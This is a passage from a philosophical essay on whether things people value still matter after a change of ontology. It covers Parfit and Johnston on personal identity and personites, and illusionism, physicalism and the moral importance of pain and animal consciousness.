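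One reader of Dai's essay thought that valuing things that aren't real poses a far harder problem than valuing real things that aren't basic. If everything a person values is real, they should in principle be able to restate those values in terms of basic physics, even if the restatement is very long. That wouldn't help a person who loved the gnomes, because there are no gnomes for physics to describe.

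Some cases are hard to place on either side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher James Cornman read Richard Rorty as saying that talk about sensations refers to brain states in much the way that talk about Zeus's thunderbolts refers to electrical discharges. That reading made it harder to say how eliminating sensations would differ from reducing them. Although Zeus isn't real, the flash is, so someone who loved thunderbolts for their brightness can go on loving them as electricity, while someone who treasured them as messages from Zeus has lost what they valued. Whether a thing is more like the sock or the ghost can therefore depend on what a person valued about it.

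Yudkowsky suggests that people whose values grew out of a false theory can return to the feelings they had before they adopted it. Suppose people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that the fluid was what made warmth good. When they learn that there is no caloric, they could give up on warmth or look for the nearest thing to caloric, which might be electricity. But they could also attach their original feelings about warmth to the disordered motion that heat turned out to be. Similarly, someone who thought that goodness was whatever God wants, and then lost their faith, could return to the sense of right and wrong that the theory was supposed to explain. Yudkowsky expects most confused people to find this more appealing than despair or a search for a substitute God.

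Falling back on earlier feelings works only for those who had them. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who are born feeling that their Hive Queen knows everything. When they begin to suspect that she doesn't, they have no earlier feelings to return to. They might decide to obey any queen who knows a great deal, or try to build one who knows as much as possible. A person raised in a strict faith from infancy may be somewhere between these aliens and the believers in caloric.

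People also shouldn't discard every theory along with the old ontology. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice believes in private property, and then realises that property consists of atoms and that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. Her theory didn't depend on any mistake about atoms, so she can say that she owns a changing collection of them instead of starting again from her childhood feelings about what is hers.

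Yudkowsky leaves open which moral theories people should keep. He notes that the Christian belief that God created all souls equal helped bring about opposition to slavery. Under a rule of discarding every theory with a factual mistake in its history, people might therefore lose the conviction that everyone has rights, but under a rule of keeping every theory, they would preserve a good deal of cruelty and nonsense. For an AI meant to work out what people would want if they knew more, he suggests letting one person look at the results of each rule and reject whichever is horrifying. But he acknowledges that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified by how little later people would care about a glorious death in battle, and so have chosen the rule that we think is wrong.

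## Whether persons still matter if they consist in something else

The rescue argument transfers the value of warmth to moving particles, but much more is at stake when the thing made of parts is a person. In *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit accepts that persons consist in other things and concludes that whether some future person will be *you* does not matter in the way nearly everyone supposes. The philosopher Mark Johnston replied that, by the same reasoning, nothing would matter.

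### The Teletransporter

A traveller on Earth presses a button. A machine records the exact state of every cell in his body and destroys the body, and a second machine on Mars builds a perfect copy out of new matter. The man who wakes up on Mars seems to remember pressing the button. Some people think the traveller has made a very fast journey, while others think he is dead and a replica has taken over his life.

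Suppose Anna's brother decides to emigrate this way. If it is death rather than a journey, she is losing him and not just his company. Yet she would get the same phone calls from Mars in either case, from someone with the same voice and the same memories of their childhood.

The question is about numerical identity, or being one and the same thing. Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls, while a ball remains the same ball if someone paints it red. Everyone agrees that the man on Mars is exactly like the traveller, but they disagree about whether he *is* the traveller.

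Parfit is a reductionist about persons. He thinks a person's existence just consists in there being a body and a series of thoughts, experiences and other events, with no soul or separate self in addition. Persons are still real, just as nations are real even though a nation's existence just consists in people living together in certain ways on some territory. A person's identity over time consists in physical continuity, psychological continuity or both. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping links such as memories, intentions and traits of character.

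If this is right, someone who knows what the machines do to the cells, and what the man on Mars will remember, knows everything that will happen. They can still ask whether it is correct to call that man the traveller, but this is a question about the use of words. Parfit compares it to asking whether you still have the same audio system after replacing half its components.

Most people find this hard to accept about themselves, and Parfit challenges them with a series of imagined operations. In each, surgeons replace a different percentage of a patient's cells with exact duplicates. At 0 per cent the patient obviously survives, and 100 per cent amounts to teletransportation. Anyone who thinks that teletransportation kills the traveller, and that there is always a fact about who survives, must believe that the patient dies at some critical percentage. No experiment could find that percentage,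 because whoever woke up would sincerely claim to be the patient. Parfit concludes that it does not exist, and that in some cases "Will that be me?" has no true answer.

### The argument from below

Parfit's argument that identity is unimportant has two premises:

1. A person's identity over time is nothing more than a set of other facts, such as facts about bodily and mental continuity.
2. When a fact is nothing more than a set of others, any rational or moral importance belongs to those others.
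3. So identity itself can have no rational or moral importance. Whatever matters must be among the facts that make it up.

Johnston named this the argument from below because it locates importance in the lower-level facts. One of Parfit's surgical examples shows its appeal. All of a patient's brain cells have a defect that will eventually be fatal. Surgeons could replace a hundredth of the brain with healthy replicas in each of a hundred operations, or they could remove all the old parts before inserting any new ones. The patient ends up with the same new cells either way.

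Suppose that people survive only if their brains continue to exist. In the gradual procedure, the surgeons replace a few parts at a time, so the brain continues to exist and the patient lives. In the other procedure, they remove the whole brain before inserting the new parts, so the patient dies. The procedures differ only in the order in which the surgeons remove and insert the parts, and it seems absurd to care much about that order for its own sake. Parfit argues that if the difference between surviving and not surviving consists only in this order, the patient has no reason to care much about that difference either. Changing the order would therefore have the impact of a death on the ordinary view, but almost no impact on Parfit's view.

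Parfit thinks that most of what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, and supports this with a thought experiment about division. People have lived on after losing the use of half their brain. So if surgeons destroyed half of a patient's brain and transplanted the other half into an identical body, the patient would plausibly survive. If they instead transplanted both halves, each into its own such body, two people would wake up. They couldn't both be the patient, since they are not the same person as each other, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. So neither would be the patient. But the patient's relation to each of them would be exactly the same as to the single survivor, and in that case it contained everything worth wanting. Parfit therefore denies that having two successors is like having none.

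Noonan (2024) disputes this use of division in *The Fission Argument for The Unimportance of Identity Cannot Be Correct*, building on work by the philosopher Eric Olson. The surgical schedule example doesn't depend on division, but it does need the premise about importance, which Johnston attacks.

### Johnston's argument from above

In *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?*, Hidalgo (2024) reports that Johnston extends Parfit's reasoning to the lowest level. If materialism is true, every fact consists in facts about fundamental particles. The position of an electron has no importance in itself. So if only the lower-level facts can matter, nothing matters. Johnston thinks this conclusion is absurd, and that we should therefore reject the premise that only lower-level facts can matter.

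Like Parfit, the physics reader who gave up on love assumed that something can matter only if what it consists in matters, so Johnston's reply applies equally to both.

Johnston holds instead that a whole can have a value that is not simply the sum of its parts' values. A painting can matter for its own sake, while the canvas and paint matter because they make up the painting. Likewise, a person's bodily and mental continuity matter because they make up that person's survival. Johnston calls this an argument from above. Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, gives an example. Suppose pain turned out to be the firing of one type of nerve fibre, and another type differed only in being slightly thicker. Nobody cares about the thickness of nerve fibres as such, but after this discovery we would care which type was firing, because only one type's firing would be pain.

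Johnston called his positive view minimalism. In a passage Kowalczyk quotes, he wrote that ordinary practice has "given no crucial hostages to metaphysical fortune". People save for old age and dread operations without first establishing that they have souls. If their concern never depended on having a soul, they lose no reason for it when they learn that souls don't exist.

Hidalgo objects that Johnston supports minimalism mainly by criticising reductionist arguments. Even if all those arguments fail, some other practice might depend on a metaphysical belief. Parfit's imagined operations suggest that many people believe their identity must be all or nothing, but people can hold a belief without basing their concern on it. To find out whether their concern depends on the belief, one would have to see whether the concern changes when they lose the belief.

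### Parfit's answer and what is left of each side

Parfit agreed that the lowest-level facts are not always the ones that matter, and restricted his premise to cases where the higher-level fact is merely conceptual. Someone who knows that several trees are growing together on a hill, and then hears that there is a copse there, has learned a word but nothing new about the hill. Parfit thinks that facts about personal identity are related in this way to facts about bodies and minds. Facts about a person are not related in this way to facts about particles, because someone could know how every particle in the person's body moved, and understand the language perfectly, without being able to work out everything relevant about that person. So the restricted premise doesn't imply that only facts about particles matter, and nihilism does not follow.

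Parfit supports this claim with the case of a patient who will never regain consciousness but whose heart is still beating. Even if we agree that the heartbeat does not matter in itself, someone might say it matters because it makes "alive" the correct word for the patient. Parfit replies that this treats language as more important than reality.

Hidalgo reports Johnston's reply that nobody could discover reductionism just by thinking about the concept of a person. Parfit himself rejected souls for lack of evidence, and allowed that good evidence of reincarnation would have counted in their favour. So the link between persons and continuity is not conceptual, and even the restricted premise doesn't apply to it. Hidalgo thinks this defeats Parfit's answer.

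The rejoinder seems less decisive than that. Whether there are souls is an empirical question, but Parfit asks what is left to find out after someone has settled it. He says that the person working out the facts about identity must have no false beliefs about what persons are. Given that there are no souls, it is hard to say what a patient facing the two surgical schedules still doesn't know.

Kowalczyk raises a stronger objection, that all the facts about bodies and minds are compatible with there being no lasting persons. Whatever connects those facts to persons must therefore be more than a rule about words, since words can't bring new things into existence. A Parfitian would say that a person is no more an extra thing, beyond a body and mind, than a copse is beyond its trees. The dispute is then about whether persons are like copses in this respect, and neither side has an argument that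 should convince the other.

Parfit's result is narrow but important. If two futures differ only in what we would call the people in them, that difference is a poor reason for terror. Johnston's view still holds in ordinary cases, where identity and continuity go together. The argument from below shifts importance from identity to continuity, but doesn't show that any importance is lost. Parfit also believes that continuity matters less than people thought identity did, which requires the further claim that some of our concern for our own future depends on an illusion about the self. Neither Parfit nor Johnston thinks that people stop mattering because they consist of particles.

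### Persons as useful fictions

Hidalgo thinks reductionists can do better by going further than Parfit did. He defends a Buddhist view as the philosopher Mark Siderits interprets it, though other scholars read the Buddhist texts differently. This view distinguishes ultimate truths, which describe reality as it is independently of our concepts and interests, from conventional truths, which use fictions that reliably help people act successfully.

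On this view, nothing with parts ultimately exists. A whole can't be identical to its parts, because it is one thing and they are many. If it is distinct from them, it still seems to get all its properties from them, so there is no need to suppose that it exists as well. The argument applies to laptops and chariots as well as people. Only dharmas ultimately exist, which are simple instances of properties such as wetness, heat or painfulness.

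The concept of a person is still useful as a convention because it reduces suffering. People who identify with their future selves look after their health and save for retirement. Holding people responsible gives them a reason not to commit crimes. So although Anna's brother is ultimately a ghost in the earlier sense, it is conventionally true that she has a brother, and he is worth keeping in the everyday ontology.

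Johnston's argument depends on some facts consisting in others, and Hidalgo points out that ultimately nothing consists in anything. A critic could restate the argument: only dharmas, the basic things, are real, and dharmas don't matter, so nothing matters. Hidalgo answers that some dharmas do matter, because painfulness is bad, pleasantness is good, and both are dharmas.

This solution works only because the list includes feelings. Physicists' lists don't, so someone who thinks that pain itself consists of particles can't use it. Much of ordinary morality is also lost at the ultimate level, because rights, promises and special duties to family all presuppose persons. Hidalgo accepts that without persons we have only impersonal reasons to reduce suffering and promote pleasure. Anna could justify her loyalty to her brother as part of a practice that makes the world less painful, but that is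 not how she values him. Hidalgo argues only that the Buddhist version handles Johnston's objections better than Parfit's does, and leaves open which is better overall.

### An ontology with too many persons

A new ontology can also cause trouble by adding things. Many philosophers think that objects extend through time much as a road extends through space. On this view, Mark's whole life is one long object, and the stretch of it from his twentieth birthday to last Tuesday is another. During those years, the shorter object has the same body as Mark and thinks the same thoughts. Johnston calls such shorter-lived, person-like parts of a life personites.

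Kowalczyk adapts an example of Johnston's in which Mark is going to Budapest for three months. Mark enjoys talking to people in their own language, so he takes a month-long intensive Hungarian course. He finds it very hard, but once he arrives he is glad he took it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the course subtracts 4 units of value and speaking Hungarian in Budapest adds 12.

| | The course | The trip | Total |
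|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | −4 | +12 | +8 |
| A personite that ends before the flight | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| A personite that begins on arrival | 0 | +12 | +12 |

The middle row covers a great many personites. Suppose that Mark is 30 and has sixty days between the course and the flight, and count only personites that begin and end at midnight. Those in the middle row could begin on any of about 11,000 nights before the course and end on any of the sixty after it, so about 660,000 of them take the whole course but end before Mark reaches Budapest.

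It would be wrong to make 660,000 people study for a month so that someone else could enjoy a holiday. If personites have the same moral status as persons, Mark seems to do just that when he studies for a month for the sake of a holiday. *Are Personites a Problem for Endurantists?* points out that a visit to the dentist raises the same problem. On the same assumption, a child would have grounds to complain that homework is unfair.

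Johnston thinks personites would have this status mainly because moral status seems to be intrinsic, meaning that it depends on what something is like in itself. A man exactly like Mark, except that he died the night before Mark's flight, would certainly have counted morally, and one of Mark's personites is just like that man from beginning to end. Since Johnston finds the consequences intolerable, he concludes that there are no personites. He also thinks that any naturalistic account of persons, which explains their identity by bodily or psychological continuity, implies that personites exist, and he takes this as a reason to reject naturalism about persons.

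Critics have challenged this argument at several points. Kowalczyk argues that the same reasoning implies that there are many cats wherever we would normally count one. All of a cat except its tail is just like a cat that never had a tail, so if being a cat is intrinsic, that part must be a cat too. The same goes for the cat minus a whisker or a paw. Hardly anyone accepts this, and the natural lesson is that an exact duplicate of a cat need not be a cat if it is part of a larger one. In the same way, a personite inside Mark could lack the status that a short-lived man would have had.

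Johnston also argues that the two differ only in whether the life goes on afterwards, which looks too trivial to affect moral status. Kowalczyk replies, using Johnston's own argument from above, that the difference could matter because it determines which of them is a person.

We usually think that a later benefit makes up for an earlier burden if both fall to the same person. Kowalczyk suggests replacing sameness of person with psychological continuity, the relation that Parfit cared about. Mark in the classroom is psychologically continuous with Mark in Budapest, so the trip makes up for the course, even for a personite that ends in between. Johnston finds this unfair to personites, because they are compensated through someone else's pleasure. But a patient who endured a painful treatment and then divided would be in the same position. The benefits would go to two people who were not strictly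 the patient, and it would be odd to call the pain uncompensated.

*Are Personites a Problem for Endurantists?* questions whether naturalists need to believe in personites. Without making any mistakes, people could talk about "the Grote Professor", the holder of a chair at University College London, as a single being who was Canadian from 1988 to 1998, later became British, and did not exist between 1982 and 1988. It would not follow that an extra thinking being shares the office with the person who holds the chair. A new way of describing the world doesn't always commit us to new things in it. This reply is open only to people who don't believe that lives have temporal parts.

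Register (2023), in *How to Explain the Importance of Persons*, allows that personites exist and can think, but argues that persons are special because they are the objects of a pattern of self-concern. When Mark winces at a stubbed toe, dreads a speech, resents an old insult or imagines becoming a father, his feelings are about someone with a past and a future, not about a personite that ends at midnight the night before a flight. The personite shares Mark's thoughts, but those thoughts express no concern for the personite in particular.

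This fits the attainable-utility account well. The utility function that makes the course worthwhile is Mark's, and it covers the trip. Nobody in the classroom judges the course by what it does for a personite. One difficulty for Register's view is that people's self-concern may not extend over their whole lives. Someone might not care what happens to them after they develop severe dementia, and then start to care at 60. Register accepts that such a life might contain two beings with different interests. This is less tidy than ordinary morality, but it may be familiar to families who have to choose between a patient's earlier and present wishes.

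Kowalczyk thinks that even without personites, a deeper question remains about why it should matter that a burden and its reward fall within the same life. The existence of immaterial souls would not settle it, since one could equally ask why it matters that the reward goes to the same soul.

### Monks, death and generosity

Parfit reported that becoming a reductionist changed how he felt. *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy* (Wilkinson, 2023) quotes his account from an earlier book, in which he wrote that his life had seemed like a "glass tunnel" with darkness at the end. When he changed his view, the walls disappeared. Other people seemed closer, and he wrote that his death "seems to me less bad". Parfit later redescribed his death as meaning only that, after a certain time, no thoughts or experiences would be connected in certain ways to his present ones.

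Wilkinson distinguishes the claim that reductionism makes it *rational* to care less about death from the claim that reflecting on reductionism will *actually* lead people to care less. On the first claim, Wilkinson cites an objection by Patrick Hummel. If reductionism only gives us a new description of death, then taking comfort in it "seems to treat language as more important than reality", which is what Parfit accused his opponents of doing. In *Survival by Redescription*, Hummel also uses the argument from above, on which death could be bad whatever the value of the facts that make it up.

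The claim about people's actual feelings is easier to test. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) compared Tibetan Buddhist monks and nuns in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi and Americans. The researchers first checked that the groups differed in their beliefs. In one survey, 520 people rated from 0 to 100 how connected they would be to themselves in a week, a year and five years. The Americans averaged 78.7 and the monastics 6.1, with the other groups between 49 and 57. Every monastic answered 0 for five years ahead. On a scale from 1 to 7, the monastics' belief in an unchanging core self averaged 1.71, compared with 5.45 for the Americans and 5.38 for the Hindus. When asked what reassured them about death, 95 per cent of the monastics ticked the statement that no self stays the same over time.

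The researchers therefore expected the monastics to be less afraid of death and more generous. They gave 1,585 people a questionnaire that included four items about the destruction of the self. They also asked 1,181 people to imagine having six months to live and a single dose of medicine. They could take the dose and live six months longer, or give it to a stranger with the same disease, who might gain anything from a month to more than five years.

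| Group | Fear of the self's destruction (1 to 7) | Would keep the dose whatever the stranger gained |
|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 3.63 | not asked |
| Non-religious Americans | 3.33 | 31.2% |
| Hindus | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Christian Americans | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Lay Tibetans | 3.04 | not asked |

The results went the opposite way on both measures. Thirty Buddhist scholars, answering as a good Buddhist should, had averaged 2.23 for fear. The monastics believed in an afterlife as much as the other religious groups did, so a lack of that belief can't explain their fear. Their overall fear of death was unremarkable, but their fear of losing the self stood out.

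A misunderstanding of the questionnaire might explain some of this. On the fear items, 1 meant "totally correct" and 7 "totally incorrect", and the researchers reversed the scores afterwards. On the questions about a core self, 7 meant strong agreement. If the monastics had mixed up the two scales, their true average would be $8 - 5.74 = 2.26$, almost exactly the scholars' ideal. This is only a conjecture, and the lay Buddhists did not score as high on the same questionnaire. The medicine task did not use that scale, and its result was just as surprising, but there the monastics may have thought that they would do more good with six months than a random stranger would with years.

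Nichols and colleagues suggest that the monastics sincerely deny the self but still feel that they have one. Someone who remembers a first kiss feels that it happened to *them*, even if they deny the self. In a famous Tibetan autobiography, Milarepa describes being overcome with grief on finding his mother's bones, and he sounds as though he is describing something that happened to him. The doctrine may be better at removing belief in a soul that survives death than at removing the sense of being one person during life. If so, death threatens the only self the monastics still feel they have.

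Buddhist philosophers have long made a similar distinction between a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, which reflection can remove, and an innate one, which only prolonged meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators. The innate sense of self closely resembles the item marked "Self" in Dai's everyday ontology, and the monastics seem to have added a doctrine to that ontology without replacing it.

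The study makes Parfit's experience a poor guide to what most people would feel if they came to accept his view. It doesn't show that he was mistaken about his own feelings, since he may have been unusual. He also expected reductionists to go on feeling, at some level, as if their view were false. The monastics weren't followers of Parfit, who thought people remain connected to their future selves and that these connections matter. They reported no connection at all with themselves in five years' time. Because the study compared existing groups, it also can't show that the doctrine caused the fear.

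The results also bear on Johnston's minimalism. The monastics had given up the belief in a lasting self but were still concerned for themselves, as he would predict if that concern never depended on the belief. However, if metaphysical beliefs made no difference, the monastics should have been about as afraid as everyone else. They were much more afraid, which is hard to explain on his view unless something else about monastic life was responsible.

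## Whether pain still matters if experience is physical or illusory

In Dai's everyday model, pain is a label attached to a person, but a model that lists only particles has no such labels. Hidalgo's Buddhist reductionist can still call pain bad by treating painfulness as basic. Anyone who thinks only the particles are basic has to find another way to explain why pain is bad.

Suppose Maria breaks her wrist. Nearly everyone would judge this bad, and most would say that is largely because it hurts. Physicalists and illusionists agree that pain is not a fundamental part of the world, but they would revise Maria's understanding of it in different ways.

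### The state and the felt quality

Philosophers call a state phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. There is something it is like to have a broken wrist, but usually nothing it is like to digest breakfast. Physicalists, or materialists, hold that Maria's pain exists and consists in some physical or functional state. A functional state is identified by what it does, such as seizing her attention and making her want relief. Illusionists deny that there is a private felt quality in addition to what such a state does. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* (2024), Keith Frankish suggests that the brain monitors its own complex reaction to an injury and represents it in a simplified form, which convinces people that they are aware of a simple inner awfulness. He compares this to a computer's graphical display, which lets people control the machine without understanding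 it.

For a physicalist, Maria's pain is real, like the sock, so the rescue argument applies and whatever the pain consists of is just as bad. For an illusionist, the felt quality of her pain doesn't exist, like the ghost, but her reaction to the injury does. Whether the broken wrist is as bad as she thought then depends on which of the two she minded, which may be hard for her to tell because she has never had one without the other.

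Frankish quotes the philosopher Galen Strawson's complaint that if illusionists are right, nobody has ever suffered, in spite of famine, bereavement and torture. Frankish replies that when Hippocrates proposed that epilepsy was not a divine affliction, he did not deny that people had seizures. Similarly, both sides can point to the state someone enters after a punch on the nose and disagree about its nature. This is a good answer to the charge that illusionists deny pain, but it leaves open whether the state is as bad as people believed if it lacks the felt quality they thought it had.

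### Kammerer's challenge

François Kammerer (2020), in *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, takes up this remaining question. Kammerer is an illusionist and wants to know what the view would cost. The main argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some felt qualities, such as the awfulness of pain, would be bad in themselves if they existed.
2. People ordinarily believe that injuries involve such qualities.
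3. If illusionism is true, no injury involves them.
4. Nothing else about an injured person makes up exactly for the missing badness.
5. So if illusionism is true, injuries are less bad than people ordinarily believe.

To support the first step, Kammerer imagines a man who wakes every night, spends an hour in pain so intense that he can't move, and has forgotten it by morning. The hour leaves no trauma, so the natural explanation is that it is bad because of how it feels. Even an illusionist can accept this, just as people can agree that a dragon would be frightening without believing in dragons.

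The fourth step depends on Piotr's zombie twin, an exact physical duplicate of Piotr who has no felt experience. For the same hour each night, the twin wants his state to stop and judges it to be awful, in the purely functional sense of "want" and "judge". Kammerer thinks this is bad, but not as bad as Piotr's hour. If the felt quality alone accounts for how bad Piotr's pain is, the twin's functional state could be exactly as bad only by an amazing coincidence.

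An illusionist who thinks that *only* felt qualities can make anything good or bad has to conclude that nothing matters. One who accepts the first step but not this claim can say that pain is bad but less bad than people suppose, which is the answer Kammerer prefers. One who rejects the first step may be able to say that pain is as bad as people suppose, but has to explain away most people's reaction to Piotr.

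Kammerer's preferred answer would change how some events compare with each other. Suppose that Maria rates a week of toothache at −8 and breaking a promise to a friend who has died at −5, and decides that illusionism removes half the badness of pain. She now rates the toothache at −4, so the broken promise is worse. If she valued only pleasures and pains, halving them all would leave every comparison unchanged, but Kammerer points out that this way of limiting the disruption doesn't work for someone who also values anything else.

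### What we imagine when we imagine Piotr

Frankish thinks Kammerer trusts the comparison between Piotr and his twin too much. To imagine Piotr, Frankish recalls the worst pain he has had and tells himself that it has a special inner quality. If illusionism is true, the pain he recalls was a functional state, and the special quality is only a theory he has added. To imagine the twin, people think of a few abstract "desires" and "judgements", which seem less terrible than a remembered pain. Anyone who could imagine the twin's state in full detail would be imagining the same state as Piotr's, so it would be no coincidence that the two were equally bad.

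Kammerer could insist that we imagine a pain that has the felt quality. Frankish replies that, if illusionism is true, nobody has ever had such a pain, so he has no idea whether it would be worse than one without it. He also considers a case with the felt quality but none of the reactions, in which Piotr is in excruciating pain without being tense, distracted or anxious, without wanting relief, and without even believing that he is in pain. Frankish can't really imagine this, and certainly doesn't find it worse than having all the reactions and no felt quality.

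Another of Kammerer's cases, however, suggests that reactions to pain aren't all that makes it bad. Andrei feels an hour of bliss every night, although his brain and body are in exactly the same state as Piotr's. If only reactions mattered, Andrei's nights would be as bad as Piotr's, which Kammerer finds intuitively unacceptable.

These cases are weak evidence for either side. They separate feeling from reaction, which nobody has experienced separately, and people's answers seem to depend on which one the story describes more vividly. Kammerer anticipated a reply much like Frankish's and considers it the most attractive one for an illusionist who rejects the first step. But he thinks the difference between Piotr and the twin should then disappear for someone fully convinced of illusionism, and he isn't sure it does. Illusionists, however, expect the illusion to survive a change of opinion,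 just as the Sun still seems to move across the sky after people learn that the Earth is turning. A lingering sense that the twin is better off is therefore weak evidence against the reply.

Illusionists also need to explain what makes pain bad. Frankish argues that pain is bad because it seizes our attention, disturbs our thoughts, and leaves us helpless, afraid and desperate for relief. He counts this badness as intrinsic because these reactions are part of the pain, not later consequences of it. On his view, the pain of Maria's broken wrist would be bad even if the wrist healed overnight and disrupted none of her plans.

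### Ethics without sentience

Kammerer (2022), in *Ethics without sentience*, argues that physicalists have a similar problem, even though they accept that pain exists. Sentience is the capacity for phenomenally conscious states, and many philosophers think it gives a creature its special moral importance. Kammerer compares it to a "magic bullet", because it is supposed to settle many moral questions at once, and to a "black box", because people rely on it without agreeing on what it is.

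One of Kammerer's arguments is that physicalism, if true, weakens what had looked like the best evidence that pain is bad, though it doesn't show that pain isn't bad. Few beliefs about value seem as secure as the belief that pain is bad, because anyone in pain seems to see its badness directly. But pain also seems, from the inside, to be something non-physical that we know immediately. If physicalists are right, introspection is wrong about that, which is a reason to be more careful about relying on it for beliefs about value.

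Kammerer suggests basing ethics on something like desire instead. Most judgements about injuries would survive this change, but the reason for them would be that an injured animal usually wants its state to stop and the state continues. We can define desire by its function, without relying on introspection. It comes in many degrees, from a bacterium that, on some views, values some conditions over others, to a person who wants a friend to flourish and also wants never to stop wanting this. There would therefore be no sharp line between creatures that matter and creatures that don't.

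Leonard Dung has defended the importance of sentience against these arguments. According to Kammerer's reply, *Sentientism still under threat* (2024), Dung's main point about introspection is that it can be wrong about some things and reliable about others. People can tell pain from the smell of hot chocolate, even if they misunderstand the nature of both. Dung groups the judgement that pain is bad with the reliable judgements, because it doesn't imply that pain is non-physical. Kammerer answers that this judgement seemed so secure because we seemed to know our pain immediately, which is one of the things introspection gets wrong. Similarly, one error in the Bible should trouble a reader who thought it infallible much more than a reader who expected a mixture of history and mistakes.

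This reply works only against certainty. Someone who admits they could be wrong about the badness of pain can still be about as sure of it as of anything else in ethics. Kammerer accepts that it is hard to say how much the justification is weakened, and he mainly argues against the claim that conscious states matter far more than their closest unconscious counterparts.

Appealing to desire probably does not avoid the difficulty either. People's desires probably seem important to them partly because of how hunger, fear and longing feel. If so, a concept of desire that leaves out these feelings may also leave out much of the reason to care whether desires are satisfied.

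### How special is consciousness?

In *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness* (2012), Geoffrey Lee argues that if consciousness is a complex physical or functional property, it belongs to a family of similar properties and nothing makes it stand out from the rest. An alien might have no conscious states but have other states that play much the same role in its life. On the resulting view, which Lee calls deflationary pluralism, consciousness is real, but several similar properties are about as significant.

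Lee's argument is conditional on physicalism and mainly concerns whether consciousness marks a deep division in nature. This bears on ethics because people usually think a zombie's pain matters less on the grounds that it is nothing like real pain. If the two are only slightly different in nature, it is harder to see how one could matter much more than the other.

Lee compares this to Parfit's view of persons, but Parfit refused to extend his reasoning to consciousness. He imagined an insect or an extraterrestrial that wriggles after an injury, and supposed that we know everything about its behaviour and nerves. He found it incredible that there might be nothing left to discover about whether it was unconscious or in great pain. On Lee's view, no complex physical property could make the difference between those two states as great as Parfit took it to be.

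One answer is to reason from the top down, as Johnston did about persons. Anyone who has had a migraine has reason to think that it matters, and can conclude that whatever it consists in matters too, without having to see neurons as important in themselves. This supports the importance of human pain, but it can't show that pain is *uniquely* important, because none of us has ever been in the alien's state. Lee's conclusion is less bleak than it sounds, because if the alien's state matters about as much as ours, we could care more about aliens rather than less about our own pain.

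Andrew Lee's *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* (2025) argues that phenomenal consciousness is what makes something a welfare subject, a being for which things can go well or badly. If so, consciousness could mark a deep division in ethics even if it doesn't mark one in physics. One objection is that this view favours conscious beings as a speciesist favours humans. Lee's *Speciesism and Sentientism* (2022) responds that some non-human animals clearly have interests, whereas no non-conscious thing clearly does. Geoffrey Lee's alien challenges this claim, since it is hard to see why a state so similar to consciousness should give its owner no interests at all.

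### Three definitions of pain

Physicalism may also leave some questions about pain without an answer. *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* (Jonathan Birch, 2022) considers a common version on which we identify conscious states by noticing them in ourselves and meaning "that sort of thing", rather than by a definition. Birch borrows a comparison from the philosopher Peter Carruthers, in which someone often calls a district "that sort of neighbourhood". Where this person lives, the districts with little poverty are also the ones with few guns. In a country where the two don't go together, we could drive the speaker around and ask which districts count. But nobody can experience an octopus's states from the inside and report whether they are the same sort of thing as a toothache.

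To see what follows, take three simplified definitions of pain:

- **Broad function:** a signal of injury reaches the systems that control an animal's attention, learning and choices, and makes it try to end its state.
- **Narrow function:** the signal does all this and also reaches systems for remembering past events and imagining future ones, as it does in people.
- **Neural:** a certain kind of activity occurs in the neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain.

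The reef crawler, a hypothetical clever sea animal, has no neocortex and can't recall particular events or imagine the future. It behaves like the octopuses in an experiment by Crook that Birch describes. After an injection of acid, those octopuses groomed the injection site until they received a local anaesthetic, and later preferred the chamber where the anaesthetic had brought relief.

| Case | Broad function | Narrow function | Neural |
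|---|---|---|---|
| Maria breaks her wrist | Pain | Pain | Pain |
| Surgeons set it under a general anaesthetic that works | No pain | No pain | No pain |
| A reef crawler tears a limb | Pain | No pain | No pain |

People can safely judge, without choosing a definition of pain, that Maria's injury hurt her, that this was bad, and that the surgeons were right to use an anaesthetic, because every translation supports these judgements. The compromise of trusting whatever every translation supports covers nearly everything that people say about pain in healthy adults.

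Even if zoologists knew everything about the reef crawler's nerves and behaviour, it would remain unsettled whether its injury counts as pain. Two of the three definitions count against pain, but a majority can't settle the question, since anyone could change the tally by adding more definitions. Tom could put probabilities on his two translations of love because he thought that one of them might be right. But if our concept of pain doesn't determine which of the three definitions is right, there is no right one to assign a probability to.

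Another philosopher, Nicholas Shea, suggests choosing the property that best explains why our inferences about consciousness succeed. For example, we expect people to remember what they consciously experience better than what they perceive unconsciously. Birch thinks this may help us choose between a broader and a narrower function. It doesn't help us choose between a function and the neurons that carry it out, because in humans both explain these successes equally well.

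### Acting without an answer

We have to decide how to treat a reef crawler even though there is no fact about whether it is conscious. Birch considers four rules for such cases, all of which he finds troubling. One lets us choose whether to treat such animals as conscious, provided we are consistent. But a single arbitrary choice would then determine how we treated birds, fish, crabs, insects and perhaps future robots and AI systems.

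The second rule is to treat these animals as fully conscious whenever they might suffer. Under this rule, if we could save either Maria or a reef crawler from torture, but not both, Maria would get no priority for being the only one who is definitely conscious. The third rule always puts the definitely conscious first. The fourth gives them a fixed extra weight, though nothing in biology determines how much. If Maria's pain has three times the weight of a reef crawler's, four crawlers with equally severe injuries should come before her, but at five times the weight she should come first.

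Birch objects to the third and fourth rules by imagining a species of bird that evolves a human-like capacity for ethical thought. The birds notice consciousness in themselves, but it is indeterminate whether their concept of it refers to a function they share with us or to a neural mechanism that only they have. They could use the same rules to justify giving humans lower priority than themselves.

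Kammerer's proposal does better here than any of the four rules. The reef crawler wants its state to end, on any reasonable functional definition of wanting, which gives us a reason to help it whether or not we call the state pain. We would still have to decide how much its desire matters compared with Maria's. Kammerer reports that the philosopher Brian Cutter treats this kind of indeterminacy as an argument against reductive materialism. Birch is more cautious, since it would be wishful thinking to reject a theory of the mind because its consequences are bleak.

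### Dai's fetuses and animals

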